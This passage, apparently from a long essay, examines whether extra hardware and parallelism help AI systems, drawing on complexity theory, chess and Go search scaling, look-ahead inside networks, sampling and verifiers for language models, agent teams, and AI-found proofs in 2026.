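| Written reasoning | Serial depth that grows with the text | All problems in P, if the chain is long enough |

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory with a task much like a shell game, in which each move rearranges five objects in one of 60 ways. The researchers trained small transformers to write down the running result after every move. The models solved games of every length tested, up to 128 moves, but their answers fell to chance when the researchers erased these running results. Yet combining adjacent moves in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, would reduce 128 moves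 to one in only seven rounds. The game is therefore serial for a model with a fixed number of layers, but not in the stronger sense that applies to circuits.

He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of larger models on two mathematics tests, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the problems require many serial steps, because nobody knows how well a model could do on them in a single pass. The written reasoning also often states the answer, so erasing it removes the answer too.

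Taking many steps in a row doesn't always give a model more serial depth. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, may take hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network has constant depth and the output has a fixed size, a well-trained diffusion model can solve only problems that a constant-depth circuit can solve, even with unlimited steps.

### Whether NP-hardness makes extra hardware worthless

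In the LessWrong exchange, the commenter who guessed that people use parallel Monte Carlo search was pessimistic about brute force. Exhaustive search is easy to split among processors, but the number of candidates can grow so fast that even a huge machine solves only toy problems. Another participant cited the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. This person said that doubling the hardware lets a program handle 1,001 cities instead of 1,000.

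The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. In the best-known exact method with a guaranteed time limit, each extra city roughly doubles the work, so doubling the hardware allows about one more city, as the participant estimated. But no computer could use that method for even 100 cities. Doubling the hardware still halves the time needed for a problem the program can already solve, a point made in the original post.

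The argument assumes that P and NP are different, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast method of solution. Most complexity theorists believe this, but it was still unproved in December 2026. In November, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers had long regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP. The proofs show that the work needed for one particular calculation grows faster than any fixed power of its size. The best known method takes exponential time, which is far longer than the minimum the proofs establish. An Oxford researcher quoted by 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, thought that P versus NP would need new methods.

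The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that we can infer little from results like these about what an intelligent system can achieve, because they usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases of a completely general problem, and practical tasks are rarely like that. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Another program turned a planning task into a logical puzzle with nearly 20 million true-or-false variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds without undoing any choices.

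These examples show that some large NP-hard problems can be solved, but they are better evidence for the value of heuristics than for the value of more hardware. The number of possible routes through 85,900 cities has more than 380,000 digits, so doubling the hardware would not noticeably speed up an exhaustive search. The programs succeed because they rule out nearly all the routes without examining them.

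Gwern also argues that a small advantage can be decisive in competition. By the usual rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against the strongest human player at his peak. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every problem in NP quickly, because their heuristics would only need to be less imperfect than ours. This is a good reply to the claim that NP-hardness protects people from being outperformed. It doesn't establish how much hardware a given advantage would require, and Gwern accepts that the last fraction of a per cent of improvement can require enormous resources.

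Approximation doesn't help with every task. A code-breaker who has 127 of a key's 128 bits right usually still can't read the message, and if there is no better method than trying every key, doubling the hardware only makes up for one extra bit in the key. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post that dismisses complexity theory as a practical limit, also accepts that some codes would probably defeat even a superintelligence. In the comments, a reader suggested that the explosion of possibilities might still be a soft limit, because intelligence eventually comes down to trying things out. The post's author replied that people design engines and computer chips with far less trial and error than evolution would need. People can do this because they know which designs to try, but more hardware alone wouldn't give them that knowledge.

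### Whether better heuristics are harder to run in parallel

The same LessWrong commenter claimed that more complex heuristics generally make a search harder to split among processors. Suppose, for example, that a chess program has found a move that keeps the game level, then sees that the opponent could answer a second move by winning a piece. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it saves the most work when heuristics put the strongest moves first.

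With 35 legal moves at every turn, an exhaustive search six moves deep evaluates about 1.8 billion final positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this to 85,749 if it always searches the best move first. But most of the reduction depends on knowing how good the first move is before considering the others. If 35 processors each start on a different first move and share no information, each must evaluate 44,099 positions, so together they finish less than twice as fast as one processor using alpha-beta pruning alone.

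The commenter is therefore right about this heuristic, but avoiding it for that reason would be a mistake. An exhaustive search would run 35 times faster on 35 processors but still take about 1,200 times as long as the pruned search on the same machine. Real chess programs also lose less than this example suggests, because their processors share results.

Alpha-beta pruning is hard to split across processors because it uses the results from some candidates to decide what to do with others, and the selection step of Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem. A heuristic that evaluates each candidate on its own doesn't have this drawback. For example, a neural network that scores chess positions needs only one position as input for each score, so 1,000 processors can score 1,000 positions without waiting for one another, however complicated the network is.

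## What game-playing programs gain from more search

We can use calculations like these to work out how much further ahead a bigger machine can look, but not how much better it will perform. Researchers can measure both in games, because programs can play one another thousands of times and receive Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91%. Ratings are relative to the other players in the pool, so ratings from different tournaments are not comparable.

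### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. It searched in parallel on 480 custom chips, each of which could examine about two million positions a second. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one original goal was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Belle, a leading chess machine of the early 1980s, examined roughly 160,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue examined about 200 million. With 35 legal moves at each turn and perfect alpha-beta pruning, a thousandfold speed-up lets a program look just under four moves further ahead.

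Deep Blue's 480 chips could together have examined about a billion positions a second, but they ran at a fifth of that speed. They also spent much of their time on positions that a single processor would have pruned. Deep Blue's designers later estimated its overall parallel efficiency, which is the actual speed-up divided by the number of chips, at about 8% in positions full of forcing moves and 12% in quiet ones. The machine was therefore only about 40 to 60 times as fast as a single chip. This supports the LessWrong commenter's claim that good heuristics can make a search harder to split up.

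The designers also thought that a single chip would play at strong grandmaster level. If they were right, adding the other 479 chips raised the machine from that level to one where it could beat the champion.

### AlphaGo's hardware

Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go, which has about 250 legal moves per turn and positions that are hard to evaluate. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. It combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. A policy network suggested moves, and a value network estimated who would win. AlphaGo averaged that estimate with the result of a fast simulated game.

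AlphaGo ran up to 64 search threads at once. To keep them from all choosing the same branch, it temporarily recorded three imaginary losses for every branch a thread was exploring.

Silver and colleagues measured the strength of different versions at two seconds per move. The last column shows the gain over the row above per doubling of the number of GPUs (the graphics processors that ran the networks).

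| Machines | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Gain per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | – |
| One | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 557 |
| One | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 112 |
| One | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 40 |
| Several | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 16 |
| Several | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 176 |
| Several | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 94 |
| Several | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 42 |

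The second GPU helped a great deal, probably because one GPU could not keep up with 40 threads. The largest network of machines had 35 times as many GPUs and 40 times as many CPUs as the best single machine, and was rated 278 points higher, or about 54 points per doubling of GPUs. A program with a 54-point lead scores about 58%. At that rate, a program would need about 170 times the hardware to become a ten-to-one favorite.

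The individual steps are less reliable than the overall trend. The version with 64 GPUs had only 12 threads and won 52% of its games against the best single machine, with an error range of 43% to 61%.

Silver and colleagues also varied the number of threads on a machine with eight GPUs. The program's rating rose from 2,203 with one thread to 2,393 with two, 2,564 with four, 2,665 with eight, 2,778 with 16 and 2,867 with 32. The average gain was 133 points per doubling of threads, but it came from using the same hardware more fully.

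Good heuristics helped much more than extra machines. The policy network had a rating of 1,517 when it played its first choice without any search. A tree search that used simulated games and simple learned patterns, but neither of the deep networks, had a rating of 1,457 and lost 78% of its games against the policy network. The complete program, which combined the deep networks with tree search, reached 2,890 on the same machine, far higher than either recognition or search reached alone.

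Later versions of AlphaGo became stronger on less hardware. *Doing more with more*, a set of conference slides, lists 176 GPUs and a power rating of about 40,000 watts for the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, and 48 of Google's own AI chips and about 10,000 watts for the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games, and it ran only 1,600 simulations per move (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

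### Exchanging training for search

Longer training can also make a program stronger, so that it needs less search during the game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training can replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that grew out of AlphaGo Zero. During training, the network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network learns to imitate the result.

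On a 9-by-9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. A program that examined 450 positions per move could therefore examine 30 after ten times the training, and two after 100 times, without playing worse. Whether the extra training saves compute overall depends on how much the program will play. Suppose the original training used as much compute as examining 100 million positions. Ten times the training would use another 900 million positions' worth but save 420 positions per move, so it would reduce total compute after about two million moves. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, and suggests this is because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

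Until a program approached perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. Jones describes this as a program winning about two thirds of its games against an opponent with half the compute, and notes that a very simple model gives the same figure. In the model, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time.

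The model is weak evidence for the LessWrong commenter's guess, even though it is a pure parallel search by random trial, because Jones varied the compute for training, not for search during the game. The fit is also approximate, since ten draws against one give a lead of 400 points, while Jones measured 500. Jones treats the resemblance as a coincidence unless it turns up in other games.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar scaling in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago. The networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much smaller than the best size given by the curve for those games. If the curve also applies to Go and chess, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same training compute, but Neumann and Gros acknowledge that it may not apply because the games differ so much. *AlphaZero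 Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such curves can be used to choose the best network size before training starts.

### Chess without a search tree

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tried to move nearly all the search into training. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

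The program scores each legal move separately and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's replies. This is technically still a search, since it tests about 30 candidates, but it looks only one move ahead. The program could score all the candidates at the same time.

In fast games on the website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because other programs exploit this program's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. When its top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, the program sometimes switched between winning plans, so the researchers had it use Stockfish in those positions.

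Adding tree search still helps. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network, looking one move ahead | Both networks with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The searchless transformer was rated 2,299 in this tournament, above AlphaZero's networks without search but well below AlphaZero with search. The programs differ in their training and in what information they receive, so the gains within each row are more informative than comparisons between programs. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a later network designed for playing strength. Without search, it finds a famous long king march played by the grandmaster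 Nigel Short.

The same tournament included two versions of Stockfish that spent about the same total time on each position. One searched each legal move separately for 50 milliseconds, and the other searched the whole position for 1.5 seconds. The second was rated 224 points higher. A single search can use its results for one move to adjust how much time it spends on the others.

### Whether reasoning is search

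Some networks play well without searching a tree, which might suggest that good reasoning does not need search. *Reasoning is not search*, a post on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from a chess game its author played online. The author wanted to move a rook out of the way of a bishop aimed at the enemy king. Most rook moves would have let the opponent give a check and then block the attack. Three moves prevented this, and the author picked one that sacrificed the rook and led to checkmate. The post describes the reasoning as finding constraints and then moves that satisfy them, with hardly any exploration of a tree.

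A commenter replied that a program with alpha-beta pruning would also explore very little if it tried the best moves first. The author answered that people narrow the options by using features of the particular problem, sometimes features they have never seen before, and that existing programs therefore need vastly more search than people do. This fits Deep Blue, but Leela with 400 simulations examines only a few times as many positions as a grandmaster reports considering.

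Using constraints to narrow the choice to three moves and then comparing them is also serial heuristic search, like solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The author's account explains why one of the two rejected rook moves was worse, but not why the other was. Like other reports of what people were thinking, it probably leaves out some steps.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

A network without a search tree may still work out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares at every layer. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to where Black must capture it, then checkmates with a rook.

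To find out which squares mattered, the researchers altered a position slightly, ran the network on it, and copied the numbers for one square into a run on the original position. The square where the player's next move after the immediate one would land, such as the rook's in the example, was unusually important. Changing its numbers in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the immediate move, no other square had a third of that effect on average. A simple classifier could also identify the square of this future move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

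Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it considers alternatives. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the first move of another. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the evidence for the seventh is weak. This is parallel search on a small scale, covering a few lines of play in a single pass through the network.

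The network's final move is sometimes worse than one found in an earlier layer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move each layer would choose. Playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh, then to 2,268 after the last four. But in more than 8,000 puzzles, an earlier layer had the winning move and the final output was a different one, usually quieter and safer. When the researchers reduced the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A tree search could also recover the lost solutions, given enough simulations.

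### A planner that works from both ends

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in search algorithm or model of the game. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activity which way it would later push a box off each square.

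The classifiers showed that the network extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route ran into an obstacle, the network often replaced it with a longer one. Working from both ends reduces serial depth, since a route of ten squares takes five rounds instead of ten. The plans became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving.

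These patterns could have been a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network, so the researchers tested whether changing them affected the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the activity pattern for "never go here" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer changed, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns. Similar changes to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. The plans therefore help cause the agent's actions.

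Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Separate groups of units represent movement in each direction, and their connections extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases its last few steps. Stronger routes also suppress weaker, conflicting ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence of the same mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

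Bush and colleagues compare the process to a parallel search from both ends. It also resembles parallel settling, because pieces of routes support or suppress one another and, as in the spacetime attractor, the process doesn't have to score each complete plan separately.

*Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, an older LessWrong post, guessed that a network that had to learn Monte Carlo tree search might run it a million times less efficiently than a version written by engineers. Its author had very little confidence in the argument and later warned against assuming that the post still represented their views. The Sokoban results suggest that a network can avoid this inefficiency by learning a different planning method that suits its parallel structure. Bush and colleagues note that networks of this type play Sokoban better than MuZero, a program with a built-in tree search.

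### Recognition that contains search

Leela's policy network works by recognition if judged only by its inputs and outputs, because it goes from a position to a move in one pass. But its internal activity represents future moves that affect its choice, so it also does part of what a search does. Training further blurs the distinction between recognition and search, because some of what the network recognises was learned from the results of earlier tree searches.

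The same could be true of people. A grandmaster who finds a strong move in five seconds may have recognised a pattern, looked ahead quickly without being aware of it, or remembered the result of analysis from years before. The network might also have learned to look ahead internally when it predicted people's four-in-a-row moves better than a search model did. So we can't rule out search just because we don't see a search tree.

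### What does not carry over from games

Search works unusually well in games because their rules are exact. A chess program can follow a line for 40 moves and compute exactly which position will result. If a model of the real world predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it has only a 67% chance of getting 40 steps right, so looking further ahead soon stops helping. A game program can also use the rules to list every legal move, whereas a scientist has to think of possible experiments before choosing among them.

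A program can also simulate a game extremely quickly. AlphaGo's fastest policy chose a move in two millionths of a second, so it could play out a 300-move game in less than a thousandth of a second. Testing a drug on patients, by contrast, can take years, and a faster computer doesn't shorten the trial unless researchers can replace part of it with an accurate simulation.

Finally, every game ends with a result that nobody disputes. This gives programs a perfect verifier for training and researchers a clear measure of progress. A company's strategy or a new law is much harder to judge, even years later. If the measure of success is faulty, a wider search is more likely to find a bad option that happens to score well.

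## What language models gain from thinking longer or in parallel

Only some of the tasks language models do, such as writing formal proofs, have a verifier as exact as the result of a game. How much a model gains from extra test-time compute therefore depends on how well its best answers can be picked out, and on whether it uses the compute for one long chain of reasoning or for many separate attempts.

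### Ways to choose among many attempts

Majority voting needs no verifier. A program asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and takes the most common final answer. Voting amplifies the model's existing tendencies. If only two answers are plausible and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if the model is right only 40% of the time. Voting suits only questions with short answers, because two correct essays almost never match.

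A verifier can pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives. The program draws many complete answers and keeps one that the verifier accepts or scores highest. The verifier may be exact, like a proof checker, or another neural network trained to estimate whether a solution is right.

Tree search uses a network of this kind to score unfinished solutions. The model might write 16 possible first steps, and the program keeps the four with the highest scores. The model then writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats. A bad first step wastes only a few lines of work, but each round can't start until the previous one has been scored.

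In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% at least once in 250 attempts, as judged by the software's own tests. On competition mathematics, a small Llama 3 model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But without an exact verifier, the best method of choosing among its answers was right on only 40.5% of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000, so it often missed correct answers that the model had produced.

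Charlie Snell and colleagues compared methods on mathematics problems of varying difficulty. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. Tree search helped on fairly hard problems, but on easy ones it tended to find steps that the verifier rated too highly. Matching the method to the difficulty worked as well as simply choosing among complete answers, and used about a quarter of the compute. On the hardest problems, no method they tried helped much.

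### One long chain or several shorter ones

Developers have since trained models to write much longer chains of reasoning, which raises the question of when a longer chain stops helping. *ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared long chains with parallel ones in two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. The last three rows have the same total token limit.

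| Method | 1.5-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of up to 16,000 tokens | 49.2% | 67.4% |
| One chain of up to 128,000 tokens | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Majority vote among eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker, eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens | 63.2% | 77.0% |

ParaThinker is a modified model that writes several chains at once, each without access to the others. Each chain begins with a different learned marker, which steers the model towards a different approach. As soon as one chain ends, the program stops them all, and the model composes a single answer from everything it has written. With two chains, a majority vote can only settle a disagreement at random, and it did no better than one chain (49.3% for the smaller model). ParaThinker reached 54.9% with two, so it must do more than count answers. Extra training data doesn't explain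 the gain, since the original model did not improve when the researchers trained it on the same solutions.

Wen and colleagues blame the poor results of long chains on "tunnel vision", meaning that a model's early words commit it to an approach it can't escape. To test this, they had the model continue from the openings of failed solutions, up to 1,600 tokens long. The longer the faulty opening, the less often the model recovered. A chain of Monte Carlo samples has a similar weakness, since a bad starting point can affect the samples for many steps. When several chains run separately, an early mistake in one doesn't carry over to the others.

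The comparison is less even than it looks, because the token figures are limits rather than amounts used. A model that has settled on an answer after 20,000 tokens will usually stop there, whether its limit is 32,000 or 128,000. The line for single chains may therefore be flat partly because these models fail to use the extra tokens, rather than because more tokens wouldn't help.

Parallel chains help only when each is long enough to finish a solution. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the smaller model solved 23.5% with a single chain of up to 8,000 tokens. ParaThinker solved only 7.9% when it divided the same 8,000 tokens among eight chains, since few solutions fit into 1,000 tokens. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, one chain solved 27.4% and eight chains solved 48.1%.

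Parallel chains also save time. Wen and colleagues found that a graphics processor answering a single question took less than twice as long to write 16 chains as to write one of the same length. To produce each token, the processor has to read the model's billions of parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. If it is writing 16 chains, it can use each parameter 16 times after reading it once. But a company with many customers already uses the spare capacity to answer other customers' questions, so it would pay much more for 16 chains than for one.

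Other work favours longer chains of reasoning. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra gave five open models equal token budgets on three hard tests. They compared independent attempts with sequential ones, in which the model sees its earlier work and tries to improve on it. Sequential attempts did better in 95.6% of the comparisons, by up to 46.7 percentage points. Also in 2025, Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues showed that on some problems about tracing connections through a network, one long chain can replace an exponentially growing number of short ones. This is because a model that stops halfway along the route can only guess where it leads, and a vote among such guesses gives almost no information about the answer.

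These results can be reconciled. Wen and colleagues let a single chain run longer, while Sharma and Chopra prompted the model to reconsider, which the long chains in the first study may have lacked. The models and prompts also differed. A model needs as many serial steps as the problem requires. Beyond that, fresh attempts seem to help if the model would otherwise repeat itself, and revision helps if it can recognise its own mistakes.

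### When the verifier makes mistakes

A fallible verifier limits what any number of attempts can achieve. Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier accepts every correct answer but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then correct with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *p* and *f* are both 1%, this is about 50%. Drawing a million answers instead of a thousand makes it almost certain that the verifier will accept something, but the accepted answer is still wrong half the time. On a harder problem, where one answer in 1,000 is correct, an accepted answer is correct 9% of the time. The verifier is therefore less reliable on harder problems, where extra attempts would be most useful. Cutting its error rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct on the first problem from 50% to 99%, which no amount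 of sampling could do.

More attempts can even make the final answer worse. If a verifier scores the attempts and a program keeps the one with the highest score, a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer with some feature the verifier scores too highly. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose until they drew about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall.

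Tests of computer programs have the same weakness. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2024 that among programs that passed a standard set of tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail a more thorough set than those written by stronger models. Repeated attempts therefore could not make a weak model as reliable as a strong one. If a wrong program did real damage, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

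### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reasoning models learn to write long chains of reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, in which a verifier checks their answers and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether this training gives a model new abilities or only helps it find solutions it could already reach sooner. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after the training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

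The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the original was ahead by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts. With enough attempts, the original models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes sampling more efficient and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did widen that range.

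One objection is that some of the original models' successes may have been lucky. In the mathematics competition that researchers use most, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read some of the solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning, and they saw the same pattern in programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely. Xumeng Wen (who was not involved in ParaThinker) and colleagues replied with a study that counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on competition problems however many attempts they allowed. But they used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on a fallible verifier too.

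Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied differently, arguing that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model often succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed every time. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a small model does in practice, at least on kinds of problems that were rare in its earlier training.

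The two sides also disagree less than their wording suggests. A model that chooses words at random has a tiny chance of writing any given solution, so strictly speaking, training can only change the odds. Raising them from one in a million to one in two would save hundreds of thousands of attempts, and without a verifier, it makes the difference between a usable answer and none. Jones measured a similar trade-off in Hex, where a better-trained program needed less search to play equally well.

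### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or searching the web, and see the results. Several agents can divide a task among themselves instead of each attempting the whole. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several assistants did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's internal research tests. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a related test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens.

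In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, task and organisation, keeping token budgets equal. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a company's accounts separately, a team with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each action in that task changes which materials are available for the next, so the agents could divide little of the work, and they spent part of their budget communicating with one another.

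Teams can also multiply mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured about 17 times as much error spread among agents working independently as in a single agent, and about four times as much when a coordinator checked the work. The LessWrong commenter's preference for one smart person with 100 days over 100 smart people with one day fits the results for Minecraft but not for the accounts. Newer models may well coordinate better than those of 2025, but they still can't divide work in which every step depends on the previous step's result.

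### A proof by 10,000 agents

Large teams of agents have their best chance in mathematics, because the proof checker Lean can verify each piece of their work. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had roughly 10,000 agents working simultaneously and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

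If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent a message about every 20 minutes. A single agent writing at the same speed would have needed a century to write as much as all of them. Each agent's output was also about 800 times as long as one of ParaThinker's 16,000-token chains, so the project combined very long serial work with many agents working in parallel.

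OpenAI searched in parallel by setting some groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations never break down and others to prove that they can. But later stages of the work also depended on earlier ones. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a similar problem for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to start from. Later it collected the most useful findings from each group and shared them among the groups, including the one that went on to succeed. Ten thousand isolated attempts would have had neither the earlier solution nor the shared findings to build on.

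Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price. OpenAI did not report a run with fewer agents, so nobody outside the company can say whether 1,000 agents would have taken ten times as long or finished nearly as fast.

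Writing a known proof in Lean is easier to divide among agents than finding the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude translated the known proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. That averages about 14 lines a second, which suggests that many copies were writing at once. This is possible because an agent can use a theorem before anyone has proved it, as long as all the agents agree on its statement. Deciding which intermediate theorems to aim for is harder to divide.

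### The proofs of November 2026

Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much less about their proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the warm-up problem for P versus NP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude discovered the result and wrote the 70-page paper and some 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), OpenAI's proof followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later and used a different approach, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes both proofs as verified in Lean.

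Neither company seems to have published how many agents took part, how many attempts failed or how long the models reasoned. These figures can't be inferred from the length of the finished proofs. OpenAI's Lean code is six times as long as Anthropic's, but that could reflect a longer argument, a wordier style or less use of existing theorems. Still, two different proofs on the same day suggest that the best models had become capable of solving the problem, and that neither company's success was a rare stroke of luck.

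In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In a letter quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and finding the right place to apply them to the real problem. According to the letter, Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge, contributing dozens of surprising steps, including the decision to link a long chain of constructions known as theta lifts.

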